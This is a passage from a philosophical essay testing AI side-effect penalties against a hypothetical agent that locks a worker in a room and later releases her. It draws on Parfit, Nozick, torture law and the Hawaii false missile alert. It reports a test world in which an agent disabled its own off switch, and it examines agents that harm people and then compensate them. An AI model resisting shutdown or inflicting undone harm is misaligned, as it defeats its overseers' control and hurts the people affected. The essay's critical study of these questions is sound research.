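One argument for using the agent's options anyway is that they are a fair proxy. Overman and Bayati argue that an action with large effects on many auxiliary goals probably has a large effect on the goal that matters. This is plausible for a fire in the building but not for Ann's door, which matters a great deal to her and hardly at all to most goals an agent might have.

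*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which offers a definition for insuring software agents, goes further in the same direction. An action has a side effect under this definition only if it makes a difference to certain outside systems, compared with doing nothing, and the agent could not freely and instantly reverse that difference on its own. An agent that locks a door therefore causes no side effect if it can unlock the door at once, even if the lock is one of the systems covered.

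Switching to Ann's options would not make the penalty measure her welfare. The penalty would be 0.5 whether she was banging on the door or working happily without having noticed. Such a penalty is closest to Hanser's account, on which losing a basic good is a harm in itself.

The other obstacle is that V describes only what can still happen from the present state, so it excludes hours that have already passed. Suppose V is Ann's remaining welfare until ten at night, and we use the stepwise baseline and count only losses. At two o'clock, with the door open, she has eight hours at 10 ahead of her, or 80. In the usual inaction rollouts, the agent does nothing after locking the door, so she has eight hours at −5, or −40. The agent therefore receives a penalty of 120 for locking her in, even if it lets her out at three.

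Lindner and colleagues suggest projecting the agent's current policy instead. They give the example of an agent that can jump but, under the usual rollouts, can't plan its landing. If the policy is to release Ann at three, the projection is 65 and the penalty is 15, which equals the harm under the lifetime version of the counterfactual account. If the policy is to keep her until ten, the penalty is 120. This is a large improvement, but it penalizes the agent in advance for a plan, and an agent that reconsiders at three still has no reason to open the door.

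Attainable utility also differs from any account of harm because it penalises gains as well as losses. Krakovna and colleagues found a reason to penalise gains in a test world where the agent could disable its own off switch. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch when relative reachability or attainable utility penalised only losses, but not when they penalised every change. An agent that gains power over its surroundings may be dangerous even if nobody is worse off yet. But a measure that treats gains and losses alike can't distinguish injuring people from helping them.

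Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The controller will choose a reaction that makes a little toxic waste over one that makes a lot of oxygen. If it found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, the penalty would discourage that too.

### The bucket of water

Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Reversible changes*, argues that no neutral measure of change could work. If he is right, the designer can't solve these problems just by finding such a measure and applying it to the right person. In his example, a robot has to cross a shallow pool, and a bucket of water stands in its way. The fastest route is to run through and kick the bucket into the pool. The bucket's water has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's. Can the robot reverse what it did?

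Suppose a robot spills a bucket of water into a pool. If people care only about having a bucketful of water, the robot can refill the bucket from the pool. If someone had balanced the salts in the water for an industrial process, restoring them will take a lot of work. If the water came from the last bath a woman's husband took before he died, nothing will bring it back. The robot's movements and the water are the same in each case, so we can't tell from physics alone whether the earlier state has returned.

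Armstrong adds that the robot can't always play safe by walking round the bucket. Almost every action is irreversible by some standard, so an agent that avoided all such actions could do almost nothing. Sometimes the robot should kick the bucket rather than walk round it, and it can work out when only from people's preferences.

Alexander Turner replied that this was the wrong problem. He said attainable utility was meant to stop an agent from taking power away from people, not to work out how much people mind about things, and that it depended little on literal reversibility. He also thought that a reasonably farsighted agent would walk around the bucket, because kicking it would disturb most of the agent's auxiliary goals. With this reply, Turner gave up any claim that the measure can tell the three buckets apart.

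Krakovna agreed with Armstrong's central point, that a measure with no information about human preferences cannot distinguish valuable water from ordinary water. She suggested two ways to add some. The designer can lower β when the task is urgent, so that an agent running to put out a fire may kick over the bucket. The designer can also give more weight to the states or goals people care about, perhaps by inferring them from how people had arranged things before the agent arrived. She thought this was acceptable as long as the measure needed less information than learning human values in full would require. Armstrong replied that they fully agreed, and conceded that a low-impact agent needs only some of people's preferences, because people with very different values can agree on what counts as low impact.

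Two other replies were attempts to do without preferences. Michael Cohen suggested that the cost of recreating the water might be enough, since losing a cheap mixture would hinder most goals only a little and losing an expensive one would hinder them more. He was very unsure that attainable utility would work this way. Even if it did, this approach would handle the industrial bucket but not the bath water, which is worthless to almost everyone except the widow.

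Donald Hobson proposed, as a rough sketch, a test based on later consequences. The robot gets an hour to act and an hour to reverse what it did, and we check whether anything significant turns out differently, such as a reactor exploding because the salts were wrong. Armstrong answered that what people accept as the same situation doesn't correspond to physical quantities of this kind. Ann's case supports him, because the agent can lock her in during the first hour and unlock the door in the second without causing anything like a reactor explosion.

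By 2021 Krakovna had gone a little further and said on AXRP that a useful measure probably couldn't be free of human values. She still thought a separate penalty had an advantage over learning values in general, because people could inspect that part of the reward and see what it discouraged.

Weights do help in Ann's case. If we put all the weight on the state in which she is free, the penalty is 0.01 for locking the door and zero for unlocking it, so it no longer gives the agent a reason to keep her there. But with the stepwise baseline, the total penalty is also 0.01 if the agent holds her for a year, because weights only reflect which states matter, and the lost time isn't a property of the state. Inferring preferences from the arrangement of the building has a similar limit. We may learn that people like doors to open, but we would learn little about how much an hour matters to Ann.

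### Penalties that include other people

Alamdari and colleagues put other people into the objective directly. In the simplest of their 2021 formulas, the agent receives its ordinary reward at every step, and at the last step it also receives

γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) V(s′)

Each V is a guess at how well things will go for others from the final state s′, and P(V) is the probability that the guess is right. Alamdari and colleagues call α₂ a caring coefficient because it sets how much other people's prospects count. In one variant, only the worst-off person counts. Another gives no credit for leaving people better off than they were at the start, so it combines the starting-state baseline with other people's prospects. Alamdari and colleagues admit that even this version might let an agent do damage and then do enough good to make up for it.

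All these formulas count other people only when the task is over. If the agent finishes just after three, Ann has seven hours at 10 ahead of her whether or not it locked her in, so the hour she spent locked in adds nothing to the penalty. Counting her does now give the agent a strong reason to release her before it finishes.

One of their own examples fits the formula badly. Several agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. Alamdari and colleagues report that an agent that cares about the owner a little takes the longer path, while one that cares a lot loses 50 points building a fence to keep others out. The fence fits the formula because it protects the owner from whoever comes next. But if the owner is upset while the agent is crossing, the 20-point loss falls in a period that the formula leaves out.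 Under the formula, the agent has a reason to take the longer path only if the trampling still harms the owner after the agent has left.

The same paper has another formula that does count the meantime. Leaving out the agent's uncertainty about what other people want, its reward at every step is

α₁ r₁(s, a, s′) + Σᵢ αᵢ rᵢ(s, a, s′)

where r₁ is the agent's own reward and each rᵢ is what person i gets at that step. Alamdari and colleagues introduce it with an agent that carries a tool around for a whole shift after it has finished with it, while others wait.

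The formula was tested in a small world where two agents each needed the only key to a factory. When the first agent gave the second almost no weight, it left with the key, and the totals were −24 for itself and −123 for the other. With a weight between about 0.011 and 1, it returned the key on its way out, and the totals were −25 and −33. With a weight above 1, it let the other go first, which reversed the totals to −33 and −25. Both agents finished their tasks in the last two cases, so the one that went second lost eight more points only because it had to wait.

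With this formula and a weight of 1, the agent loses 15 points for Ann's hour of confinement and more for a longer one, but a good enough dinner would cancel the loss. The lifetime version of the counterfactual account gives the same results. Because the formula has no baseline, failing to give Ann a pleasant surprise counts as much as taking away something she had. The agent also needs a good estimate of how Ann is doing, and Alamdari and colleagues say they have not addressed how to get one.

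*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024), the group's later restatement, leaves this formula out. It describes a robot chef in a shared student kitchen that should clean up, leave some milk and keep the place safe for people with allergies. One version of the reward depends on whether others can still do what they want to do, which is closer to Ann's complaint than a reward based on the agent's own options. But every formula in the paper adds the term for other people only in the final state, so a robot that occupied the stove all evening while a hungry student waited would lose no reward.

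*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) does apply its penalty during the task, averaging the losses an action causes across several imagined sets of values. But the penalty uses the stepwise baseline, so it also would not count the time Ann spends waiting.

Some work from 2026 scores what happens along the way. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines harm at each time step as the loss to individuals who do worse under an action that does better on average. If shutting everyone in kept most of the staff safe from the carts, Ann could still count as harmed. *RLVP* (2026) rewards an agent for its result and separately penalises forbidden steps. One of its examples is phoning people outside business hours, which doesn't affect whether a billing dispute gets settled. In a test on computer-terminal tasks, this method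 cut harmful actions roughly sixfold compared with rewarding results alone, at about the same low success rate. The penalty covers only rules that a program can check, so someone would have to think of a rule against locking people in.

Penalising harm to others can also make an agent less useful. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language-model agents that do favours for one team at the expense of an absent one. A penalty for harming the absent team reduced the share of risky favours that did harm from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent. It also reduced the share of favours the agents granted from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent, and the success rate of the teams asking for help fell by the same amount.

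### Whether the comparison is fair

A designer of these penalties could object that the penalties were never meant as theories of harm. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes the baseline in this literature as a reference point for measuring impact and constraining behaviour, not for judging how well things went. On AXRP, Krakovna called the project "minimalistic value alignment", meaning that even an agent that doesn't do quite what we want should at least not turn the Earth into paperclips. Turner's reply about the bucket was in the same spirit. If the aim is to prevent catastrophes, it hardly matters that a penalty mismeasures the harm of an hour in a locked room.

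This is a good defence of the designers, and it answers some of the criticism, since a penalty can do its job without matching any account of harm. But some criticism remains, because some penalties fail by the designers' own standards. The designers would like the agent not to spill the coffee, but the inaction baseline allows the spill. The field also had a wider aim from early on. Alamdari and colleagues quote a 2016 paper by Amodei and others that treats avoiding side effects as a stand-in for avoiding bad effects on other people. It is therefore fair to ask when a penalty fails to track those effects, and Ann's hour is one such case.

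If the objection is right, a small penalty isn't evidence that the agent harmed nobody. The penalty for Ann's hour depends on how easily the agent can reopen a door, and that doesn't show whether the no-harm claim or the cancelled-harm claim is true. A designer who wants to ignore the hour therefore has to defend the threshold claim directly, by arguing that a safety test may leave such harms out. To count the hour, a designer can keep the penalty as a guard against catastrophe and add a separate term for how people fare while the agent is working.

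## Suffering that ends and leaves no trace

A separate term for how people fare while the agent is working would matter most when their suffering leaves no trace. Suppose Ann is claustrophobic. When the door locks at two, she panics and spends the hour shouting and struggling to breathe. At three the agent opens the door, and she takes a drug that erases every memory of the hour. Her pulse and stress hormones return to normal, and she has no new fear of small rooms. No test of her body, her mind or the building could show that the door had been locked that afternoon. She has also lost an hour, but this example concerns only the panic.

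No existing drug works this well. Salis and Brenna (2022) explain in *Ethics of Amnestics and Analgesics* that amnestics, which anaesthetists use, stop new memories from forming but do not erase old ones. They may also leave implicit memories, which people can't recall but which can affect how they think and behave. The imaginary drug is useful because it completely separates an experience from the memory of it.

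Suppose the hour of panic is worth −40, on the scale where an ordinary hour is worth 10. If Ann remembered it, each of the seven hours from three until ten might be worth only 7, and her day would add up to 29 instead of the 100 it would have been worth without the panic. With the drug, those seven hours are worth 10 each and her day adds up to 50. The drug saves only 21 of the 71 points she would otherwise have lost, because she had lost the other 50 before she took it.

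This sum takes for granted that the forgotten hour belongs in the total. The argument for including it has two premises:

- Pain and distress are bad for a person when she feels them.
- Later events do not change what she felt.

So restoring everything afterwards does not remove the badness of Ann's panic, assuming that how bad it was for her depends only on what it felt like. Someone who thinks later events can redeem earlier ones would reject that assumption. But their view gives little reason to reject it here, because an hour that leaves no trace in Ann can't teach her anything or make her stronger.

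### Does suffering have to last to be a harm?

Salis and Brenna reject something close to the first premise. They define harm as a lasting fall in someone's wellbeing below what a rational person could find reasonably acceptable. They argue that if every pain were a harm, doctors' duty to do no harm would rule out almost all medicine, including vaccinations.

The distinction between pro tanto and overall harm deals with this problem. A needle can do a small pro tanto harm that the vaccine's benefit far outweighs. Salis and Brenna say that doctors must balance the duty against others, so they don't need to define harm in a way that excludes brief pain.

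Salis and Brenna's definition also has a consequence that is hard to accept. They distinguish "phenomenal" pain, the immediate sensation, from "abstract" pain, which is everything else about a painful experience, including its later effects through memory. Painkillers treat the first, and amnestics, which block memory, treat the second. They trace much of the harm of phenomenal pain to the body's response, such as a rise in blood pressure that causes a stroke. A doctor could in theory treat each response separately, they observe, with beta-blockers for blood pressure and insulin for blood sugar, so that the pain might not directly cause harm. If the doctor also gave a perfect amnestic, a conscious patient could be in agony throughout an operation and, on this definition, suffer no harm.

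Salis and Brenna don't recommend amnesia without any pain relief. As far as they know, nobody practises it, and they think that is right. They also hold that once doctors have controlled pain enough to prevent bodily damage, reducing it further is "a purely ethical imperative". It is hard to see what that imperative could rest on, except that pain is bad while it lasts.

Doctors sometimes accept pain that the patient will forget. To perform an endoscopy or set a broken bone, they often use conscious sedation, which combines an amnestic with limited pain relief. The patient is drowsy and may wince or cry out, but can't recall it even shortly afterwards. Salis and Brenna report Andrew Davidson's argument that this practice shows the medical profession treating some pain as permissible if the patient won't remember it.

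That is a fair description of the practice, but permissible pain can still count against an action. The patient needs the procedure, and stronger painkillers have their own risks, including slowed breathing and dependence, so there is good reason to put up with the pain even though it is bad. There was no such reason to put Ann through an hour of panic, since the agent was only trying to keep a corridor clear.

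Davidson's other example, infants and some people with dementia, is harder for anyone who thinks forgetting cancels pain. They can't form long-term memories, so they are always in the position that Ann's drug puts her in. If forgotten distress didn't count, an agent could frighten the residents of a dementia ward every afternoon without doing anything wrong, as long as they calmed down by evening. *Iatrogenic Torture* (Marks, 2008) reports that people have used this reasoning to justify operating on premature babies and circumcising newborn boys without anaesthesia. After talking to his own doctor, Marks also suspected that surgeons ignore signs of pain in sedated adults because the patient "won't remember anything". He calls the principle an unexamined assumption.

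The person banging on the door at half past two seems to have been Ann, so it is hard to defend the principle by saying that pain a person can't remember didn't happen to *her*. *Amnesia, Anesthesia, and Warranted Fear* argues that the prospect of amnesia gives patients no reason to fear a painful procedure less, and that a mistaken view of personal identity is one of three errors that may make people think otherwise. If someone had told Ann at five to two what was coming, the promise of the drug would have been a poor reason to stay calm.

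People who remember no pain may still have felt it. Some patients become conscious under general anaesthesia while a muscle relaxant keeps them from moving. Anaesthetists can detect this by using a tourniquet to keep the relaxant out of one forearm and asking the patient to squeeze a hand. *General Anesthesia* puts the incidence at 5 per cent just after doctors insert the breathing tube, and notes that patients rarely recall these episodes. Studies that rely on recall can miss such experiences. In *Incidence and predictors of postoperative recall of propofol injection pain*, for example, 102 of 1,043 patients remembered the next day that the injection of an anaesthetic had hurt, but others may have felt the same pain and forgotten it.

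### Parfit's two operations

Nothing that happens at four o'clock can change what Ann felt at half past two, so the second premise seems almost too obvious to question. But people do seem to care much less about pain once it is over, perhaps because it has stopped mattering. The philosopher Derek Parfit devised the best-known thought experiment about this in 1984.

You are in hospital for an operation that surgeons must perform without anaesthetic. It is extremely painful, and afterwards patients take a drug that makes them forget the last few hours. You wake up and can't remember whether you have had the operation. The nurse can't remember either. You either had a ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation tomorrow. While the nurse goes to check, which do you hope is true?

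Parfit thought that people would hope for the ten hours yesterday, even though their lives would then contain more pain overall. Philosophers call this preference the bias towards the future. Parfit included the drug because memories of pain can themselves be painful, which would have complicated the comparison. Savulescu, in *Why philosophy is important to medical ethics*, notes that something similar happens to patients who wake during surgery and are then given a drug that makes them forget. He asks how bad their pain is for them once it is past and forgotten, and whether anyone owes them compensation.

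### What people say they would prefer

Psychologists and philosophers have tested Parfit's guess. Shardlow, Lee and colleagues (2025) review several of these experiments in *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory*. In one, people imagined an astronaut who gets a single disgusting meal on a long journey and can't tell whether it came yesterday or will come tomorrow. Most hoped it was over. In a follow-up, most still preferred ten disgusting meals in the past to one in the future.

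Other studies found a weaker bias. In *Pain in the Past and Pleasure in the Future*, Lee (2020) tested how much extra pain people would accept to have it in the past rather than the future. According to *Memory, Anticipation, and Future Bias*, roughly half of the adults dropped the preference for past pain as soon as the number of past pains rose from one to two. That experiment did not make people forget the pain, so Lee, Shardlow and colleagues, in *Past-future preferences for hedonic goods and the utility of experiential memories*, compared people who imagined permanent amnesia with people who expected their memories to return. With permanent amnesia, most adults hoped for ten painful events in the past over one in the future, as Parfit predicted. Adults who expected their memories to return had no clear preference.

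So part of what people dislike about past pain is having to remember it. To find out how much, Shardlow and colleagues asked 325 adults to imagine having an invented brain disease with two forms. One form requires an hour of intensely painful radiation treatment, which the patient will remember, and the other requires ten hours of it, which the patient will never remember. Both treatments always work.

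Only 19 of 163 people preferred the ten forgotten hours when the treatment was still to come. When it was in the past, 33 of 81 people hoped to hear that they had been through them. Another 81 people were asked which patient they would rather be, also with the treatment in the past, and 22 chose the ten hours.

A second experiment asked 89 adults what news they would hope for about past treatment, and this time allowed them to have no preference. Of these, 42 preferred the remembered hour, 29 preferred the ten forgotten hours and 18 had no preference. Those 29 then picked a reason from a list:

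- Twelve thought that ten forgotten hours were less unpleasant than one remembered hour.
- Ten thought that pain they couldn't remember in some sense hadn't happened to them.
- Seven thought that forgotten pain was not unpleasant at all because it was over.

Shardlow and colleagues also asked these 29 people how long the forgotten treatment would have to last to change their minds. About 60 per cent switched by 25 hours, and about a quarter said they never would. So most of the people who chose the forgotten pain still gave its length some weight. The groups were small and all the pain was imaginary, but the results don't support the idea that people generally think forgotten pain doesn't matter.

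Parfit's case of the two operations may also be a poor guide to other cases, judging by how *Why are people so darn past biased?* explains one of its results. The study set out to repeat an earlier one with a better method and found far more people who were biased towards the *past*.

### Is the bias evidence or error?

Philosophers disagree about whether the bias is rational. Greene and co-authors describe Parfit as neutral on this, although *Old Age and the Preference for the Future* reports that he thought the bias was bad for us. He argued that growing old would be less depressing if we cared equally about past and future, because we would have more and more to look back on. Greene and co-authors add that Hedden considers the bias permissible, while Kauppinen considers it permissible only for people who never act on it. Phillips argues that such preferences are neither rational nor irrational.

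Even if the bias is rational, and Ann has good reason at five past three not to mind what happened to her, it would be strange support for the cancelled-harm claim. The bias makes past pain matter less whether or not anyone has repaired anything. The pain a victim felt during yesterday's beating is past even if the injuries are still untreated, just as Ann's panic is past. If being past were enough to cancel pain, restoring the earlier state would make no difference.

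Someone can also have the bias and accept the argument about Ann. Parfit's patient hopes he has already had the ten hours because he wants the pain to be over, but he can admit that a life with ten hours of agony is worse than a life with one. How bad the pain was for him doesn't depend on when we ask, even if what he has reason to hope for does. The contrast in Shardlow and colleagues' results fits this. People who imagined the treatment ahead of them overwhelmingly avoided the ten forgotten hours, and only the timing of those hours is different once they are over.

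We can judge an agent's plans without settling whether the bias is rational. When the agent decides at two o'clock whether to lock the door, all of the panic is still in the future, so even someone who gives past pain no weight has to count the full 50 points. The bias could at most excuse an evaluator who grades the agent after three, and that evaluator would be discounting somebody else's pain.

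Many philosophers have assumed that people aren't biased toward the future when they think about others. *Hedonic and Non-Hedonic Bias Toward the Future* tested this and found that it isn't always true. A designer who relies on ratings made after the event should therefore expect some raters to be too lenient about suffering that has ended.

### A law that asks for lasting harm

United States law contains a real test that looks for the aftermath of suffering. The UN Convention Against Torture of 1984 defines torture as the intentional infliction of severe pain or suffering, physical or mental. When the US Senate ratified it in 1994, it added that mental pain or suffering means "prolonged mental harm" with one of four causes:

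- severe physical pain, or the threat of it
- mind-altering drugs or other procedures designed to profoundly disrupt the senses or the personality, or the threat of them
- the threat of imminent death
- the threat that another person will imminently suffer any of these things

Congress put almost the same words into the criminal statute against torture, which covers acts outside the United States. In 2002 Justice Department lawyers read "prolonged" to mean lasting months or even years. A replacement memo in 2004 dropped that standard but still required the harm to continue for some time.

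Luban and Shue (2011), in *Mental Torture*, call this definition a substitution trick because it specifies what must cause the suffering and what must follow it, but leaves out the suffering itself. They argue that terror and despair count as suffering because of how they feel, and that their causes and effects are only evidence of how bad they were. A torture survivor's nightmares are further suffering, separate from what the victim went through during the torture. The statute has no such requirement for physical pain, a difference Luban and Shue attribute to a prejudice that mental suffering is less real.

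The list of causes also leaves out a good deal. An interrogator at Guantánamo threatened to have a prisoner's mother detained there, and an official report concluded that this was not torture under US law. The law also requires lasting mental harm, which an interrogator with Ann's drug could remove. If a prisoner spent an hour in terror and then forgot it completely, prosecutors would have no such harm to prove.

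Officials gave several reasons for the requirement. Mark Richard, an assistant attorney general, told senators in 1990 that mental suffering is "often transitory, causing no lasting harm". He also argued that mental pain is subjective, because what torments one person may seem trivial to another. A criminal law, he said, must be precise enough for people to know what it forbids. The government repeated the argument about precision to the UN in 1999. A clinical diagnosis made months after the event gives a court evidence besides the victim's word. Officials also worried about frivolous accusations against American police.

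Luban and Shue accept that Congress might have good reason to draft a crime narrowly, but doubt that this explains what it did. Courts often judge states of mind from the testimony of witnesses and experts. An FBI agent at Guantánamo saw a prisoner lying almost unconscious beside a pile of hair that he had apparently pulled out overnight. This was strong evidence of suffering, whatever happened to the man later. "Prolonged mental harm" is no less subjective than severe mental pain, and it is also difficult to prove that the torture caused the harm. They conclude that the main purpose of the narrow wording was to protect officials from accusations.

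They also argue that, even if the narrow wording were justified, it would be a mistake to treat what a court needs for a fair conviction as part of what makes the act wrong. They call this mistake the forensic fallacy. Their clearest example involves another part of the statute, which requires that a torturer specifically intend the suffering. American courts used this rule to refuse protection to Haitians who faced deportation to brutal prisons. The rule exists to protect defendants, but no one was on trial in these cases, and the only question was what would happen to the people sent back.

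### How far the parallel goes

SafeLife's safety score and several of Alamdari and colleagues' formulas similarly measure only the state of things after the agent has finished. They would miss Ann's panic, and they would also miss an hour of extreme suffering, which the researcher Wei Dai worries AI might cause.

A designer can also commit the forensic fallacy. There may be good reason to measure only the state of doors and files, since it is easier to measure than panic, but the panic is just as bad when it goes unmeasured.

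But a criminal statute can send someone to prison for decades, which is a strong reason to keep it narrow. A penalty that wrongly treats a harmless act as harmful usually makes an agent slower or less useful. Designers therefore can't justify leaving out Ann's panic by appealing to fairness to defendants. Their motive was also more innocent than the one Luban and Shue attribute to the government, since they were mostly trying to preserve options for later tasks.

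The statute is better than the penalties in one respect, because it covers lasting harm to the victim's mind. If Ann took no drug and had nightmares for a year, a penalty based on the state of the building would still be zero.

Designers have a harder problem of proof than courts, because an agent must estimate the suffering before it acts and update that estimate as things happen, while a jury can weigh testimony for weeks. Even so, Ann's shouting at half past two is the same kind of evidence as the hair on the prisoner's floor, and a microphone in the corridor could pick it up.

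## Fear and lost time

A microphone in the corridor could pick up Ann's shouting, but not the unease of colleagues who hear about it the next morning and worry that their door will be next. The agent has done nothing to these colleagues, so it has nothing to undo for them. The philosopher Robert Nozick thought such fear is a reason to forbid some acts outright, even if whoever does them always compensates for the damage.

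### Why not allow everything that someone pays for?

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) pictures a boundary around each person, drawn by their rights. In chapter 4 he asks why we should prohibit people from crossing it, instead of letting them cross as long as they fully compensate the victim. Prohibiting an act here means imposing a penalty on top of the compensation. Full compensation leaves the victim no worse off than they would have been without the crossing, so the dinner worth 15 points would fully compensate Ann. Letting an agent do whatever it can put right afterwards is much like letting people cross the boundary as long as they compensate the victim.

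He begins with a practical difficulty, which is that offenders sometimes get away. If p is the chance of getting caught, crossing a boundary pays on average when

(1 − p) × G > p × (C + D + E)

G is the offender's gain, C is the compensation owed beyond returning what the offender took, D is the distress of arrest and trial, and E is what the arrest and trial cost. Suppose an agent gains 10 points by locking a door. If anyone finds out, it must give up those points and also make good a loss of 15, while D and E are zero. The agent then gains on average whenever fewer than 40 per cent of cases are discovered. This is less of a worry for software that logs everything it does, provided that somebody reads the log.

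Nozick next argues that there is no reason the party who crosses a boundary should always get the best possible price. Suppose the owner of the building would pay up to $200 to keep the corridor clear for an hour, and Ann would agree to stay in her room for $50 or more. Any price in between would leave them both better off. If the agent locks her in and the owner then compensates her fully, she gets $50 and the owner keeps the entire $150 gain. The owner could instead pay what Ann would have bargained for, which Nozick calls market compensation, but the only reliable way to find that figure is to bargain with her.

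This also applies when an agent does damage in passing, without setting out to use anything. Nozick rejects that distinction in a footnote, because a place to dump unwanted effects is also a resource with a price. The agent used Ann's afternoon in this way, as a place to dump a scheduling problem.

This argument can show that the owner treated Ann unfairly, but not that any harm is left over, because it concerns who gets the gain and assumes that Ann ends up no worse off. It also fails where bargaining is impossible. Nozick accepts that we may sometimes allow a crossing with payment afterwards when getting consent first is impossible or very difficult, for example because nobody can reach the victim or knows who the victim will be. That exception rarely applies to a software agent in an office, which could have sent Ann a message.

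### Fear of an agent that repairs what it breaks

Suppose you hear that a man slipped outside someone's house, broke his arm and collected $2,000 for the injury. You might think the money was worth a broken arm. But if someone told you that he might break your arm in the next month and would pay you $2,000 if he did, Nozick expects that you would spend the month jumping at noises. If he told you instead that he might take your car, and would pay for the car and all the inconvenience, you would probably not be nervous.

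Under a system that allowed assault with compensation, many people who were never attacked would still be afraid. An attacker could pay his victim for the fear that came before the attack, but he didn't cause that fear, since the victim was afraid of attackers in general. Nobody would compensate the people who were afraid but never attacked. Nozick calls acts that cause this kind of fear public wrongs, and thinks the public has a legitimate interest in stopping them.

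Nozick considers several ways round the argument. One is to pay victims at once and bribe them to keep quiet, so that news of attacks frightens nobody. But people would still know that the system allowed attacks, and they wouldn't know how common the attacks were. Another is for the attacker to announce his plans and pay everyone whom the announcement frightens. Hardly anyone could afford this, and people would worry about announcements they had missed, though Nozick admits that this remaining fear might be too faint to justify a ban. Fear is also hard to price after the event because it looks so different in hindsight. In another footnote, he asks whether victims should judge their compensation at the time of the act or of the payment, and remarks that the later date would encourage boundary crossings, since "time heals wounds".

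Nozick raises two objections to his own argument and doesn't fully answer them. The first is that it is puzzling why people would be afraid if they know they will end up no worse off. They would still be afraid even if they were paid $500 more than full compensation and a machine broke their arms, so that nobody could go too far. His answer is that people fear parts of a package, such as the pain, whatever they think of the package as a whole. This seems true, but it doesn't show that the fear is reasonable. The second objection is that people who grew up with random assaults might get used to them. If so, fear wouldn't be a deep explanation of why assault is forbidden.

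The second objection matters more for undone harms. Staff in Ann's building might get used to the agent too, and after a year the locked doors might frighten nobody. But Ann would still lose a good hour if she were locked in for that long. The argument from fear therefore strengthens the case against the agent, but it can't replace an account of what happened to the person locked in the room.

Fear could add a lot to the harm. Suppose fifty people work in the building, and once a week the agent locks one of them in for an hour, lets them out and ensures they are fully compensated. If knowing this takes a tenth of a point off each of the forty hours that the other 49 work, they lose 196 points a week between them. The compensation covers only the 15 points lost by the person locked in.

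Even a penalty that measured everyone's welfare would miss most of those 196 points if it used inaction as the baseline. On any given day, the staff would have been almost as nervous if the agent had done nothing, because they know what it is allowed to do. The penalty would count only the extra fear caused by news of that day's incident. Nozick recognizes that his own argument considers the consequences of *not prohibiting* an act as well as those of the act itself, and he calls this a departure from the natural way of thinking about what to forbid. A designer would likewise have to compare a building where the agent may lock doors with one where it may not.

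The contrast between the arm and the car also suggests that a rule of "repair what you break" does little harm when people don't fear the loss. Few people would worry about a file that might vanish for ten minutes and come back. Being shut in is more like the broken arm, and so are humiliation and disgrace, which Nozick lists among the things people fear even when they expect to be compensated.

### An alarm that officials withdrew

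Something close to the cases Nozick imagined happened in Hawaii. At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, people across the state received a warning that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. An employee of the state's emergency agency had sent it during an exercise, believing the threat was real. The agency withdrew the warning at 8:45 through the same channels. There had never been a missile, so nothing people had been worried about had changed since 8:06.

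The psychologists Nickolas Jones and Roxane Cohen Silver studied people's anxiety before and after the alert. UC Irvine's *Tweets show lingering fear after Hawaii’s false missile alert* reports that they analysed 1.2 million tweets by 14,830 people who probably lived in Hawaii, from six weeks before the alert until 18 days after it. They measured the share of tweets that contained words such as "afraid" or "worried". Warren's *Hawaiian tweeters displayed heightened anxiety for days after false missile alert* (2019) reports that this share stayed around 3 per cent in the weeks before the alert and reached about 8 per cent on the day. It rose throughout the 38 minutes, began to fall after the all-clear, and took two days to settle.

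Jones and Silver also sorted people by how anxious their earlier tweets had been. In *A Big Social Media Data Approach to Studying the Psychological Impact*, Jones reports that anxiety stayed high for 41 hours in the least anxious group and for 23 hours in the middle group. Even after 41 hours, the least anxious group used more anxiety words than before the alert. Such words became less common in the small group whose earlier tweets had been the most anxious.

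Some of this may be an artefact of how people were sorted. People picked because they used no anxiety words for several weeks will probably use a few later, with or without a missile alert, and people picked for using many will probably use fewer. So the overall rise and its slow decline are better evidence than the differences between the groups. Warren adds that Twitter users aren't typical of the population and that emotional words may be a poor guide to what people feel.

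Murthy, Krishna and colleagues (2019), in *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*, read 5,880 original tweets about the alert from the 38 minutes before the correction and 8,650 from the 38 minutes after it. People expressed shock and fear in both periods. After the correction, they also began to blame the agency, complain that they hadn't known how to take shelter, and ask how they could trust the next alarm. DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues (2019), in *Death was not in the agenda for the day*, surveyed volunteers recruited through social media and email, and some described lingering symptoms of traumatic stress. People upset by the alert may have been more willing to respond, so we can't infer from the survey how common those symptoms were.

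The University of Georgia's *Don’t panic*, a summary of the same survey, reports that most respondents spent the time looking for confirmation instead of running for shelter. But respondents expected to trust a future missile warning less than a future tsunami warning. Silver was also surprised that anxiety persisted even though 35,000 users had passed on official corrections. Some people weren't sure they could believe those corrections.

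That last problem would be worse for an agent that corrects its own false message, because the reassurance would come from the same agent that had just misled everyone. We shouldn't assume the effect would be as large in Ann's office, since few things are as frightening as a nuclear missile. But it does show that after a false alarm is withdrawn, people can stay afraid for much longer than the alarm lasted.

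### Beliefs as side effects

The vase, sushi and door examples all involve physical side effects. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) extends the idea to epistemic side effects, which are changes in someone's knowledge or beliefs that an agent causes although its objective didn't explicitly call for them.

Such changes come in several forms. If I eat the cake you left in the fridge, your belief that there is cake becomes false. If a robot moves your keys, you may no longer know where they are. Even a true belief can be harmful. In one of their examples, Bob wrongly thinks a shopping mall is closed during a pandemic. His virtual assistant tells him it is open, so he goes there and catches the disease.

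Klassen and colleagues adapt the group's earlier method, which gives the agent an extra reward according to how well other people can do once it has finished. In the last step the agent receives

α₁ · r + γ · α₂ · E[V(h, s)]

As in the earlier formulas, r is the task reward and α₁ and α₂ are weights. The new variable h is the history of what the person has observed. V(h, s) is how well the person will do from the final state s onwards if they act on what they have seen, which may be out of date or misleading.

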